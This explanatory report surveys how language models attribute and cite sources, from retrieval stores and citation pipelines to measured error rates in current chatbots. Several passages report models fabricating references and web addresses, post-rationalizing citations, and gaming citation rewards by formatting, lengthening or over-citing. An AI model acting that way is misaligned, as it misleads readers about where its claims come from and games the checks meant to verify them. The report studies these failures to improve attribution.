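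Steerling-8B finds documents with a separate search. While Guide Labs was preparing the training text, a different model computed a list of 1,024 numbers for each of about 11 billion passages. When a user selects part of an answer, a small network translates Steerling's internal state into a list of the same kind, and the program returns the passages whose lists match it most closely. The technical report calls this a proxy for influence and "not a faithful or causal account".

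In one example, a user asks whether to put all their savings into one stock. The tool returns three training passages about investing, each with a similarity of 0.96. None of the printed excerpts mentions the risk of holding a single stock. A user could read the full pages at their original web addresses, but the search doesn't establish that they support the answer.

Guide Labs also tested the search with 1,000 passages taken from the index itself, and the search returned the same passage among its top ten results 96.8% of the time. The test shows that the compressed index still works for search, but it doesn't measure how often the results support a claim in an answer or contributed to it.

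### Why the standard transformer remains the default

In the survey by Schreieder and colleagues, 72% of studies on how to attribute knowledge in the weights only tested existing models. They say few studies tried to change the model or its training data because current methods are technically difficult and have limited scalability.

One obstacle is the size of the store. The last two columns of this table are calculated from the published sizes, using 15 trillion tokens as an example of a current training collection:

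| Store | Tokens covered | Size (terabytes) | Bytes per token | Terabytes for 15 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest-neighbour model | 4 billion | 15 | about 4,000 | about 60,000 |
| RETRO | 1.75 trillion | 93 | 53 | about 800 |
| Steerling-8B's index | 1.5 trillion | 0.81 | 0.5 | about 8 |

The nearest-neighbour store is large because it keeps 1,024 numbers for every token. Khandelwal and colleagues compressed each token's numbers to 64 bytes, which would reduce the store's figure in the last column to about 960 terabytes. On WikiText-103, calculating similarity from the compressed numbers gave a perplexity of 16.5, compared with 16.06 for the full ones. Steerling's index is the smallest, but the model doesn't use it to write the answer.

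Searching also takes time. RETRO can search 2 trillion tokens in about 10 milliseconds, and it searches once per chunk, which adds about a tenth of a second to a 640-token answer. A nearest-neighbour model searches before every token, so at the same speed it would add 6.4 seconds. The database models avoid constant searching, but someone has to run a language model over the whole training collection to mark the facts, and the lookups make every answer longer.

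Borgeaud and colleagues also built RETRO models without training them from scratch. They added retrieval to existing transformers and trained only the new parts, which were less than 10% of the weights in the largest model, on 3% as much text as the original training. This shortcut doesn't make RETRO any easier to trace, because the model keeps its old weights and everything it learned in the original training.

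Better next-word prediction doesn't always lead to better answers either. *Great Memory, Shallow Reasoning* (2024) tested nearest-neighbour models on 22 datasets and found that they could help with tasks that depend on memory but struggled with reasoning. Even their correct answers often came from accidental associations. The largest store in that study had only 610 million tokens, but the researchers doubt a larger one would fix the reasoning. *KNN-LM Does Not Improve Open-ended Text Generation* (2023) found that the nearest-neighbour method didn't improve open-ended writing.

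The stored text may not be the main reason these models predict better. *Why do Nearest Neighbor Language Models Work?* (2023) recovered 55% of the improvement without a store, by combining two of the network's own internal representations. The paper suggests replacing the store with trained weights to make the model faster, but that would remove the entries a citation could point to.

Guide Labs argues that a model can be made interpretable with little loss of performance or increase in size. According to its technical report, Steerling-8B scores within about 10% of the average benchmark score of similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing. The concept layer takes up 4% of the weights, and the company expects this to fall below 1% in the largest models. *Graphical Design of Interpretable Architectures* (2026) calls Steerling-8B the largest publicly available language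 model that is interpretable by design. In June 2026, *Introducing Clarity* (Plant and Guo, 2026) announced a product based on it, which is available by invitation as a research preview. Steerling-8B shows that a model can expose its concepts with modest tradeoffs, but exposing its sources is a different problem.

In principle, a developer could make a nearest-neighbour model more traceable by raising λ, since at λ = 1 every token would come from a stored entry. Khandelwal and colleagues found that a higher value, 0.65, worked best when a network trained on Wikipedia used a store of books to predict text from books. The store reduced the network's perplexity from 34.84 to 20.47, but an ordinary transformer trained on the same books reached 11.89, with no stored entries to cite.

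## How can a system be made to cite the documents it retrieves?

Most systems that cite sources use an ordinary transformer and put documents in its prompt. The model then only has to point to one of a few numbered passages, rather than recall where it learned a fact. Picking one passage out of five takes 2.3 bits, whereas naming one of C4's passages from memory takes 28 bits.

Wallat and colleagues studied a typical system of this kind. They built it from Wikipedia and Command R+, a model with 104 billion weights that the company Cohere trained to answer from documents. Such a system works in five steps:

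1. A program splits every article into passages, here of 100 tokens, and puts the article's title at the top of each. A passage that begins "She was born in" then still shows whom it is about.
2. When a question arrives, BM25 picks 30 passages by keyword. A second program compares meanings, reorders the 30 and keeps the best five.
3. The program numbers the five passages and adds them to the prompt with the question.
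4. The model writes an answer with markers such as "[2]" after its statements.
5. The program looks up which article passage 2 came from and turns the marker into a link.

The search limits everything that follows it. If the passage with the answer isn't among the five, the model can't cite it.

### Citing while writing and citing afterwards

The model can write its markers along with the answer, as in step 4, or write the answer first and have a second program find a source for each claim. Of the approaches Schreieder and colleagues reviewed, 126 use outside documents, and of those, 58% search before the model writes and 18% search afterwards.

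Writing citation markers along with the text takes a single pass, but as *C²-Cite* (2026) notes, it depends on how well the model follows formatting instructions. Searching for sources afterwards works with any model, and the search can use the claim as well as the question. A search for "Who was Marie Curie?" might return five passages about her life, none of which mentions Henri Becquerel. A search for "shared the 1903 Nobel Prize with Henri Becquerel" is more likely to find one that does.

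A document retrieved only after the model has finished its answer can't have influenced that answer, so Wallat and colleagues call citations added this way unfaithful by design. They can show that a document supports a claim, but not that the model used the document to make it.

*Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation* (Saxena, Padia and colleagues, 2025) compared the two approaches on four sets of questions and claims, mostly with an 8-billion-weight Llama model. The "score" below is the F1 of the citations against a list of correct ones, and "coverage" is the share of those correct citations that appear in the answer. All figures are percentages.

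| Test | While writing: score | While writing: coverage | Afterwards: score | Afterwards: coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALCE (open questions) | 21 | 37 | 42 | 75 |
| LongBench-Cite (long documents) | 12 | 65 | 12 | 78 |
| REASONS (scientific sentences) | 27 | 97 | 26 | 99 |
| FEVER (factual claims) | 94 | 27 | 75 | 74 |

Adding citations after writing gave higher coverage than citing while writing on all four tests. However, it gave a lower score on FEVER, which suggests that a system is more selective when it cites while writing.

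The sizes of these differences are less certain. The paper's definition of coverage sounds the same as recall, but a recall of 27% would limit F1 to 43%, so the two columns must count different things. The systems also differed in more than timing, since the most elaborate one that cited afterwards also searched repeatedly and checked what it found. Whether a system searched mattered more than when it cited. On FEVER, adding a search raised the score for citing while writing from 27% to 77%.

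### What each method guarantees

Developers have several ways to make a model cite, and the guarantees they offer are quite different:

| Method | What it guarantees | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions in the prompt | Nothing | The model omits, invents or misplaces citations |
| Blocking invalid markers | The cited document is one of those supplied | The document doesn't support the claim |
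| Copying quotations by program | The quoted words are in the document | The words don't support the claim, or the claim has no quotation |
| Training with rewards | Nothing, but better odds | The model learns to satisfy the scoring program |

The easiest method is to instruct the model to cite its documents. In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss (2026) told the same small Llama model to cite a document only for information it had taken from that document. They gave it 6,808 questions from HotpotQA, where each answer depends on facts from more than one document. The model answered 55% of them correctly but cited exactly the required documents for only 0.1%. This test is strict, and it missed some citations in the wrong format, such as "from Document 1".

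Larger models follow such instructions better. *SelfCite* (Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists F1 scores on LongBench-Cite for models given one worked example in the prompt. GPT-4o judged whether the cited sentences supported each statement. The small Llama model scored 19.7, the 70-billion-parameter version 40.4, GPT-4o 65.6 and Claude 3 Sonnet 67.2. All four models date from 2024, so the scores are a poor guide to current models.

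Constrained decoding can prevent a model from citing passages that don't exist. Before the program picks each token, it sets the probability of every forbidden token to zero and rescales the rest. Suppose the prompt contains five passages, and after an opening bracket the model gives "2" a probability of 0.5, "4" a probability of 0.3 and "7" a probability of 0.2. There is no passage 7, so the program sets the probability of "7" to zero, and the other two rise to 0.625 and 0.375. The model can no longer write "[7]", but it can still write "[4]" when passage 4 is about something else.

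citeformer's *Verification*, the documentation of a small software library that works this way, treats existence, support and coverage as separate questions. Blocking answers only the first. For the other two, the library runs an entailment model after the answer is finished. The block also applies only to markers, so a small model may still write its own list of references with made-up authors underneath the answer.

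A developer could extend the rule and forbid a full stop until the model has written a marker. The model would then have to cite one of the five passages in every sentence, even when none of them supports the sentence. Recall might rise a little, but precision would probably fall.

### Quotations that the model doesn't write

A reader given only a link to a long report still has to find the relevant sentence. A quotation solves this, but a model that writes the quotation itself may change a word. The software developer Simon Willison describes Matt Yeung's idea of "Deterministic Quoting", in which a program copies the quotation directly from the source.

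Anthropic's developer documentation page *Citations* describes how Claude's programming interface cites documents that a developer supplies. The interface splits the documents into sentences. Claude writes its answer with pointers in a fixed format, and a program converts each pointer into a location and copies the text there. In the documentation's example, the document reads "The grass is green. The sky is blue." Claude answers that the grass is green, and the interface returns characters 0 to 20 of the document, which contain the first sentence.

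Anthropic's documentation used to say that citations were "guaranteed to contain valid pointers" to the documents. Anthropic has since removed that sentence, but one of its tutorials still says that the feature never cites a document or location that the developer didn't supply.

A valid pointer doesn't guarantee that the cited passage supports the claim. Suppose a biography of Marie Curie's daughter Irène contains the sentence "She shared the Nobel Prize in Chemistry with her husband." A model could cite this sentence for the claim that Marie shared the chemistry prize with her husband. The claim would be false even though the quotation was exact, because Marie shared the physics prize with Pierre and won the chemistry prize alone.

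The feature also doesn't guarantee that every claim has a citation. When a developer asks Claude to extract particular fields from a document, the documentation advises checking that each field has a value and a citation, because the interface guarantees neither. If the prompt asks only for structured data, the answer may contain few citations or none. Claude can't cite scanned pages without extractable text at all.

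Anthropic (2025) claimed at launch that the feature improved recall by up to 15% over most systems that developers had built themselves. Endex, which makes software for financial firms, reported that problems with invented sources and formatting fell from 10% to 0%. Both companies have an interest in the product, and the announcement doesn't describe how Endex measured these problems. A fall to zero is still plausible, because having a program do the copying prevents these errors.

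### Rewards for supported citations

Training can improve a model's choice of sources. OpenAI's WebGPT (2021) and DeepMind's GopherCite (2022) were early models trained to back up their answers with evidence from documents. GopherCite quoted its evidence word for word. Both projects relied on people to judge answers, which is slow and expensive.

In most recent work, the model learns to cite through reinforcement learning. It makes several attempts at the same question, another language model or a simple rule scores each one, and training makes the attempts that scored above the group's average more likely. *ATTRICITE* (2026) uses one of the simplest scores. A model with 4 billion weights reads a passage from a scientific paper with a citation removed, searches for the missing paper, and gets a point only if it names the one the passage originally cited. It makes eight attempts per passage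 and may name only papers that its searches have returned.

Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining the Evidence*, reward the evidence as well as the answer. Take the question "Where was the woman born who shared the 1903 physics prize with her husband?" A language model first splits it into the facts an answer depends on, here that a certain woman shared the prize with her husband and that she was born in a certain place. A second language model then checks whether an attempt names the woman and the place, whether the cited pages support each fact, and whether the supported facts connect to the final answer. The score is

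reward = A × (0.7 + 0.3 × S)

where A is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. S is the share of the facts that the attempt supports, divided by the share for the best attempt in the group. A lucky guess of "Warsaw" without sources earns 0.7, and the same answer with good sources for both facts earns 1.

BrowseComp measures how often a model correctly answers questions about facts that are hard to find on the web, but it doesn't check citations. A model with 30 billion weights scored 20.5% after learning from example searches. Further training that rewarded only right answers lowered the score to 18.9%, while training with the reward that included citations raised it to 24.8%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that rewarding only the answer encourages shortcuts, because a correct guess earns the same reward as a thorough search.

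Other results are less clear. When *DR Tulu* (2025) removed a citation reward halfway through training, the model's average score on long answers was 61.2, compared with 60.6 for a model that kept it. By then, the citation reward had contributed little to answer quality, at least compared with the project's other rewards. *MCite-RL* (2026) reports that citation precision rose slightly without any reward for it but soon levelled off, and that a citation reward led to further improvement.

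A model trained this way learns to cite whatever the scoring program accepts. The reward in *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) is 0.6 times a score for support plus 0.4 times a score for format, so perfectly formatted citations that support nothing would still earn 0.4. The judging model is also instructed to count a statement as fully supported if the source backs "most information" in it, so a sentence about Marie Curie with one wrong date might pass.

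Models can also raise their scores by citing more. To prevent this, Zhang and colleagues count at most 20 web addresses per answer. Chuang and colleagues found that their preferred answers tended to have slightly longer citations, and that a model could learn to lengthen its citations instead of improving them. They therefore added random nearby sentences to the citations in the rejected answers until the citations in both sets were about the same length.

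### A citation that fits may not be the source

All these rewards depend on whether the cited passage supports the claim, so a model can earn them by answering from its weights and then looking for a passage that fits. Wallat and colleagues call this post-rationalization, and they tested Command R+ for it with questions from Natural Questions.

They first let the model answer and cite as usual. Then they took a phrase it had cited, usually two to four tokens long, such as "Emperor penguin", and added it to the end of another document. The phrase alone gave that document no information about penguins. They ran the model again and counted how often it cited the altered document for the same phrase:

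| Document that received the phrase | Share cited for it |
|---|---|
| Random document | 12% |
| Document the model had judged relevant but not cited | 57% |
| Document the model had cited for something else | 55% |

The experiment doesn't establish the paper's conclusion that up to 57% of citations are post-rationalized. The 57% is the share of altered documents that the model cited, not the share of ordinary citations that it adds after the fact. The percentages also leave out the 30% to 37% of cases in which the phrase didn't reappear in the new answer. A model might also take its answer from the right document and then cite both that document and the altered one. The test does show that a few matching words in a document on the right topic are often enough for the model to cite it.

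Van Dort and Heuss found a possible reason inside the small Llama model. They ran it twice on questions such as "What is the capital of Uganda?", once with a document that gave the answer and once with an irrelevant one. Then they copied activations from one run into the other, a few at a time, to see which ones made the model open a citation instead of ending the sentence. One of the strongest effects came from the word "Uganda" in the question. The model seemed to mark it as a name that also appeared in the document, and copying this mark between runs could switch the citation on or off.

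The model's internal representation of the answer, "Kampala", was not among the most important influences. Van Dort and Heuss infer that the decision to cite may be made in parallel with the answer instead of depending on it. They studied one model and one sentence form, but their account fits the results on Command R+, where matching words also made citations more likely.

When the parts of the model involved in citing were made 20% stronger, the model added more than 90% of the citations it had previously left out on simple questions. On HotpotQA, the share of fully correct citations rose from 0.1% to 2.4%. The change made the model cite more often, but there is no evidence that it made the citations more faithful.

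### Removing sentences from the prompt

Removing a passage from the prompt can show whether the model used it, unless another passage contains the same fact.

Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, reduce this problem by removing many sentences at once. Their program deletes a random selection of about half the sentences, computes the probability that the model would still write the original statement, and repeats this with other random selections. It then looks for one score per sentence so that

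log-odds of the statement ≈ constant + sum of the scores of the sentences that remain

The log-odds are log(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability of the statement. The program also pushes as many scores as possible to zero, because a statement usually depends on only a few sentences. This keeps the number of runs low. In one example, 32 runs were enough for a prompt with 98 sentences.

Suppose two passages give 1911 as the year of Marie Curie's second Nobel Prize, and the model gives that claim a probability of 90% if at least one of them remains and 10% if neither does. With natural logarithms, the log-odds are 2.2 and −2.2. Both passages are missing in about a quarter of the runs, and the best-fitting score for each is about 2.2. Removing one passage at a time would have given both a score of zero.

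The method doesn't help if the year is also in the weights. The claim then stays probable whatever the program removes, and every score is close to zero. A low score for every sentence is still useful, because it shows that the answer didn't depend on the documents.

ContextCite picks the sentences that affected a model's answer, and these also make good citations. With 256 runs, the sentences it picked for the small Llama model had an F1 of 68.9 on LongBench-Cite, compared with 19.7 for those the model chose when prompted.

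Chuang and colleagues turned this kind of test into a training reward:

reward = log P(statement | only the cited sentences) − log P(statement | everything except the cited sentences)

Suppose the 1911 claim has a probability of 0.8 with the cited sentence alone and 0.1 without it. The reward is log₂ 0.8 − log₂ 0.1 = 3 bits. If the model cites an irrelevant sentence instead, the two probabilities swap and the reward is −3 bits. No person or second model has to judge the citation.

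Chuang and colleagues started from a model already trained to cite. For each statement they generated ten possible citations and kept the one with the highest reward, which raised the average F1 from 73.8 to 77.5. Training the model to prefer such citations raised it to 77.9 alone, and doing both raised it to 79.1. These scores measure whether the cited text supports the claim, while the reward was designed to measure whether the model used that text. But the reward only works if the documents change the claim's probability. If the model already knows the year, the claim might have a probability of 0.8 with or without the sentence. The reward is then zero for every possible citation, so the method can't tell good ones from bad ones in the cases where post-rationalization is most likely.

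### Did the answer come from the prompt or the weights?

In *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026) tried to tell from a model's activations whether it was using a passage or its weights. They first needed examples in which only one source was possible, so they asked three models with 7 to 8 billion weights about names from Wikipedia passages without showing the passages. If a model knew a name, they removed it from the passage, so the model had to complete a sentence from its weights. If the model didn't know the name, they left it in, so the model had to read it. This produced about 24,000 to 27,000 examples per model.

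They then trained a linear probe, which multiplies each activation by a learned number, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability that the answer came from the weights. The probe's F1 score at the last token of the name, averaged over the two kinds of answer, was 0.94 to 0.96. Programs given only the passages scored 0.65 to 0.68, so clues in the wording can explain only part of the result.

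In a harder test, Brink and colleagues used questions the models could answer from memory and added an unrelated paragraph containing the answer's words. The probe's score fell to 0.72, and the score of a more complex version fell to 0.54, barely better than guessing. The probe therefore responds partly to whether the answer's words appear in the prompt, as Command R+ did when it cited the altered documents.

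When a model already knew the answer and also had a passage that gave it, the probe attributed 87% of answers to the passage. The remaining 13% is within the range that Abbas and colleagues found with falsified dates. But nobody knows the true source in these cases, so the agreement is only mildly reassuring.

Detecting whether an answer came from the prompt or the model's weights could help catch errors. The risk of a wrong answer was up to about 70% higher when a model had only an irrelevant passage and relied on it instead of its memory, and about 30% higher when it needed the passage but relied on memory. However, the probe doesn't identify which document the model used. It also needs access to the model's activations, each model needs its own probe, and it works poorly on answers that aren't a clear name or phrase.

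### Claims that no single passage supports

Some claims have no single passage to cite, even when the system has retrieved everything relevant:

| Kind of claim | Example | What would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Inference | Marie Curie won Nobel Prizes in two different sciences | A passage for each prize, taken together |
| Arithmetic | Eight years passed between her two prizes | Passages that give 1903 and 1911 |
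| Summary | Three of these five biographies mention her wartime X-ray work | All five biographies |
| Absence | None of the five mentions a trip to Japan | All five in full, not just passages |
| Common knowledge | Chemistry is a science | Many books, though few readers would want one |

The first two fit the usual definition of support if a citation can point to several passages at once, since a reader who accepts those passages must accept the claim. The checking program must also check the claim against those passages together. The one in citeformer compares each sentence with one source at a time, so it would probably reject each year as evidence for the eight-year gap.

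Claims that link facts from several documents are harder for models to cite. The fully trained model from Chuang and colleagues had an F1 of 71.1 on HotpotQA, which requires such links, and 89.2 on summaries of government reports. The reward used by Zhang and colleagues suits linked facts better because it checks each fact separately and then checks that they connect.

Common knowledge causes the opposite problem, too many citations. In an example from Wallat and colleagues, someone asks how long Gabby, a character in the novel *The Choice*, is in a coma. The answer cites several documents for the words "novel" and "the choice", which only repeat the question, and none for "three months", the fact the person wanted. These extra citations may well be correct, so they can raise precision without helping the reader.

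### Cite or stay silent

A developer could forbid any claim without a supporting citation. In an invented example, a model answers 100 questions and gets 80 right, and the system finds support for 60 of the right answers and 2 of the wrong ones. Under this rule, the system gives 62 answers, of which 97% are right, but it withholds 20 right answers. The number of right answers withheld depends mostly on how much support the search can find.

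Two experiments suggest how much the rule might reduce coverage and accuracy, although neither tested the rule itself. On FEVER, Saxena and colleagues' selective system had a citation score of 94% with a coverage of 27%, while the less selective one scored 75% with a coverage of 74%. In Huang and colleagues' experiment on fictional documents, doing without the model's memory barely reduced accuracy when retrieval was good, but reduced it by 16 points when retrieval was poor. So the rule may do little harm in a field with a complete, easily searched collection, and a great deal elsewhere.

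The rule can also make citations worse. A model that isn't allowed to state a fact without a citation may cite the nearest passage, and the experiments on Command R+ suggest that the passage needs to contain very little for the model to cite it. Wallat and colleagues argue that when a faithful model answers from memory, it should name itself as the source or leave the citation out. Under this softer rule, readers of the invented example still get the 20 right answers, along with 18 wrong ones, and can tell from the missing citations that all 38 need checking.

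## How often do the citations of current systems hold up?

Researchers have measured citation error rates in two situations. In one, a model writes references from its weights alone. In the other, a product searches the web or reads supplied documents and cites what it finds.

### References written from memory

For *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*, Linardon, Jarman and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o in June 2025 to write six reviews of research on mental disorders. They gave it no documents and asked for at least 20 references per review. They then searched for all 176 references in Google Scholar and several other databases, and checked the named journal issue for any they couldn't find.

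Of the 176 references, 35 were fabricated, 64 pointed to a real publication but got at least one detail wrong, and 77 were correct. So 56% were fabricated or wrong. The paper's abstract gives the figure as "nearly two-thirds", which doesn't match its table.

The count is strict, since one wrong page number makes a reference wrong. The most common mistake was in the DOI, a permanent code that works as a link to an article. About 38% of the DOIs for real articles were wrong, but a reader can usually still find the article by its title. The fabricated references are worse, and surprisingly hard to spot. GPT-4o gave DOIs for 33 of them, and 21 of those DOIs opened a real article about something else.

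The fabrication rate depended heavily on the topic. It was 6% for depression, 28% for binge eating disorder and 29% for body dysmorphic disorder, which has the smallest literature of the three. One would expect this pattern if a model mostly remembers references that many texts repeat. In the review of digital treatments for binge eating disorder, the model fabricated 11 of 24 references. The researchers ran each request only once, though, so the figure for any single review could easily change on a second attempt.

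An earlier test by Walters and Wilder, *Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT* (2023), found that 55% of GPT-3.5's references and 18% of GPT-4's were fabricated. GPT-4o's 20% is no improvement on GPT-4, but the earlier test was probably easier because it used broad subjects suitable for first-year students, such as the original purpose of Stonehenge. In February 2025, researchers put 250 health questions to five chatbots, a test described in CIDRAP's *AI chatbots provide poor answers to medical questions half the time*. According to PsyPost, none produced a fully accurate list of references. All these models are more than a year old, so the rates may be too high for the models of 2026.

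### News questions

*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), which the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, produced with the BBC, reports one of the largest international tests of AI assistants that search the web. In May and June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries asked the free versions of four assistants the same 30 questions, including "Is Viktor Orbán a dictator?" and "How many people died in the Myanmar earthquake?" Each question began with a request to use the broadcaster's own material where possible. Journalists from the broadcasters rated 2,709 answers.

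They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers and a significant problem with sources in 31%. A sourcing problem could be a cited page that doesn't support the answer, a wrong or uncheckable statement about where the information came from, or no source at all. In one case Gemini answered a question about Elon Musk by presenting quotations from a satirical radio programme as fact. The link it gave for them led to a British newspaper's video that contained none of the information in the answer.

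The four assistants did very differently:

| Assistant | Any significant problem | Significant sourcing problem |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% |

The 31% figure is an average of these four, and none of them is close to it. Without Gemini, the average falls to 18%.

The journalists were well placed to notice when an assistant misrepresented their reporting. Their employers also have an interest in the result, because the same report calls for giving publishers more control over how AI companies use their content. The broadcasters were looking for ways to repeat the study regularly, according to DW's *News Integrity in AI Assistants*.

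Chatbots' answers looked better in a newer test. Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, asked six chatbots 2,100 questions about same-day BBC news over two weeks in February 2026. Many of the chatbots answered more than 90% of the multiple-choice questions correctly, according to a summary from Stanford's AI institute, HAI. They did worse in Hindi, and much worse when a question contained a slightly false premise. The test provides less evidence about their sources, because a chatbot can pick the right option and still link to a page that doesn't support it.

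### Pages visited but not cited

A system that searches can also fail to cite pages it opened. Strauss, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *The Attribution Crisis in LLM Search Results*, studied about 14,000 logs from LMArena, a website where people compare the answers of different models. For each answer, they measured the gap between the number of relevant websites the system visited and the number it cited.

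Perplexity's model, Sonar, visited about ten relevant pages per question and cited three or four. Gemini gave no clickable source in 92% of its answers, and in 34% it hadn't explicitly fetched any page. The broadcasters may have seen the same behavior a few months later. GPT-4o typically had no gap between the relevant pages it visited and those it cited, but Strauss and colleagues attribute this to logs that disclosed only some of the pages.

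They describe the gap between pages visited and pages cited as exploitation of the websites, which is a stronger claim than the counts support. A system may open ten pages, find that six repeat the other four, and write its answer from the four. Visit logs can't show whether it used the other six, but they do show that a system's citations are not a record of what it read. Systems answering identical questions also differed by more than a factor of two in the number of extra citations per extra page visited, so much of the gap depends on how developers set up the product.

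### Links that lead nowhere

The research institute Just Facts tested paid versions of ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Claude with 100 multiple-choice questions on political subjects. Its own account is Issues & Insights' *Artificial Ignorance* (2026). The questions came in a spreadsheet, and Just Facts told the chatbots to list the web addresses of the sources they had used. The four got 326 of 400 answers right and listed 419 sources, which Just Facts then judged:

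| Verdict on the source | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Exists and supports the answer | 192 | 46% |
| Page doesn't exist | 104 | 25% |
| Doesn't answer the question | 77 | 18% |
| Has nothing to do with the subject | 18 | 4% |
| Contradicts the answer | 15 | 4% |
| Contains false information | 13 | 3% |

Just Facts found no trace of 86 of the 104 missing pages in Google or the Internet Archive, so the chatbots probably made up the addresses. ChatGPT had the highest share of valid sources, at 57%, and Grok the lowest, at 32%.

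Just Facts wrote the questions to draw out political falsehoods, decided which answers were correct and judged the sources itself. Its verdicts that a source is false are the most open to dispute, and they are separate from whether the source supports the claim it is cited for. People can agree much more easily on whether a page exists.

The 25% is surprising because a far larger count found very few dead links. Ahrefs' *How Often Do AI Assistants Hallucinate Links?* looked at 16 million addresses cited by AI assistants. The share that led to an error page was 2.38% for ChatGPT, 0.87% for Perplexity, 0.86% for Gemini and 0.54% for Copilot. Search Engine Journal reports a rate of 0.84% for Google's top results. Some of the dead pages once existed, so the share of invented addresses is even lower. Ahrefs sells search marketing tools, but that business gives it no obvious reason to favour a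 low count.

The difference probably lies in the task. An assistant that runs a search and links to the results has little chance to invent a web address. One that has to fill in a spreadsheet with sources for 100 answers may write many of the addresses from memory, since they follow patterns that a model can imitate. In a March 2025 test reported in Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, eight AI search tools had to give a news article's headline, publisher, date and address from an excerpt. They got more than 60% of the queries wrong, with error rates from 37% for Perplexity to 94% for Grok 3, according to Fortune (2025). More than half of the answers from Gemini and Grok 3 contained an invented or broken address, Search Engine Land reports. These tools also had to give a particular address whether or not their search had found it.

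A model can invent the publication as well as the web address. Digital Trends reports that in a Canadian test with 839 answers, Gemini cited a news outlet that doesn't exist, examplefictif.ca, for a strike by school bus drivers in Québec that never happened. "Exemple fictif" is French for "fictional example".

### The right answer with the wrong passage

A system that works from supplied documents can still point to the wrong part of one. *CiteVQA* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 1,897 questions about 711 PDF files averaging 41 pages. The 20 models saw the pages as images. They had to answer each question and give the coordinates of a box around the paragraph, table or picture that contained the evidence.

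A program decided which evidence a question needed by hiding one element of the document at a time and having a strong model try again. If the model could no longer answer, the hidden element counted as crucial. The researchers also discarded questions that a model could answer without the document, which removes the easiest cases of answering from memory.

Another language model scored each answer from 0 to 5, and scored how well the boxes supported it on the same scale. A model succeeded on a question if its answer scored at least 4 and either its support scored at least 4 or its boxes matched at least 60% of the crucial elements.

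| Model | Average mark for answers (out of 100) | Right answer with right evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 86.1 | 76.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 87.1 | 59.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82.2 | 47.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 71.5 | 33.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B (best open model) | 72.3 | 22.5% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 85.9 | 17.5% |

GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.6-Plus answered almost equally well, but one gave the right evidence more than three times as often as the other. A reader couldn't tell this from the answers alone. The first column is an average score, so subtracting the second column from it doesn't give the exact share of right answers with wrong evidence.

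Ma and colleagues sorted the models' failures and found that imprecise boxes caused only 1% to 5% of them. Between 35% and 52% were citations of the wrong page or element, and the rest were wrong answers. But the models may have more trouble drawing boxes, and less trouble finding evidence, than these figures suggest. In the paper's own example of a failure, some of the boxes Qwen3-VL-235B drew were blank, and a mistake in the coordinates seems likelier than the model taking an empty patch of paper for evidence. The open models might therefore do better if they only had to name a numbered passage.

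The scoring may also be too generous to models that cite heavily. *Evidence Attribution in Visual Document Understanding without Coordinates or Region Labels* (2026), a follow-up on part of the same benchmark, notes that recall never falls when a model cites more. A model could therefore meet the 60% condition more often by drawing more boxes.

### Real pages from poor sources

In one of two 2026 tests that looked at who had published the cited pages, the company Forum AI asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok more than 3,100 questions about the news. The Straits Times reported the results in *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms*. The chatbots cited state-controlled media, such as Russia's RT or China's Global Times, in 35% of their answers about foreign policy. Nearly 36% of their answers about elections contained a factual error. Forum AI also found that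 the answers with the most impressive citations were the most likely to contain hidden errors. If so, readers who treat impressive citations as a sign of quality do worse than those who ignore them. But Forum AI graded the answers with its own AI model, and Anthropic responded by asking to see the data.

In September 2026, NewsGuard, a company that rates news websites, checked 168 answers about elections from seven chatbots. Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026) reports that 48.2% of the answers cited at least one site that looks like a local newspaper but belongs to a political network. Only one answer identified a site as partisan. NewsGuard sells labels that would supply this information, so it has a stake in the finding.

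Such a citation can pass every test of support. The page exists, and it may well contain exactly what the chatbot attributes to it.

### Fabricated references in published work

People have copied fabricated references into court filings, scientific papers and consultants' reports. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a brief that cited decisions ChatGPT had made up. Lawyers have continued to file such briefs, according to a Stanford article listed on the aggregator Feedbagel.

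The largest count comes from a 2026 study in *The Lancet*, summarised by Issues & Insights, which found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 peer-reviewed medical papers. Publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of them. The number rose steeply as researchers took up language models, though the timing alone doesn't prove that a model wrote any particular reference. GPTZero, which sells software for detecting AI-written text and false references, also reported more than 100 fabricated references in papers accepted by NeurIPS, a leading AI conference (Goldman, 2026, *NeurIPS, one of the world’s top academic AI conferences, accepted research papers*).

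GPTZero also examined a report on AI and customer service that the consulting firm KPMG published in October 2025, and released its findings in June 2026 as *Chasing the Hallucinations*. Of the report's 45 references, 5 were accurate, 28 cited real sources with a wrong title, author or date, and 12 were too vague to identify.

GPTZero then checked whether the 33 identifiable sources supported the claims attached to them. By its labels, 12 did, 7 did in part and 14 did not. Accurate references were no more likely to support their claims fully. Only one of the five did, compared with 11 of the 28 distorted ones. One reference was meant to show that a Japanese railway uses AI agents to recommend journeys, but it led to a 2019 press release that doesn't mention AI. Another led to a page about a telephone company's human agents.

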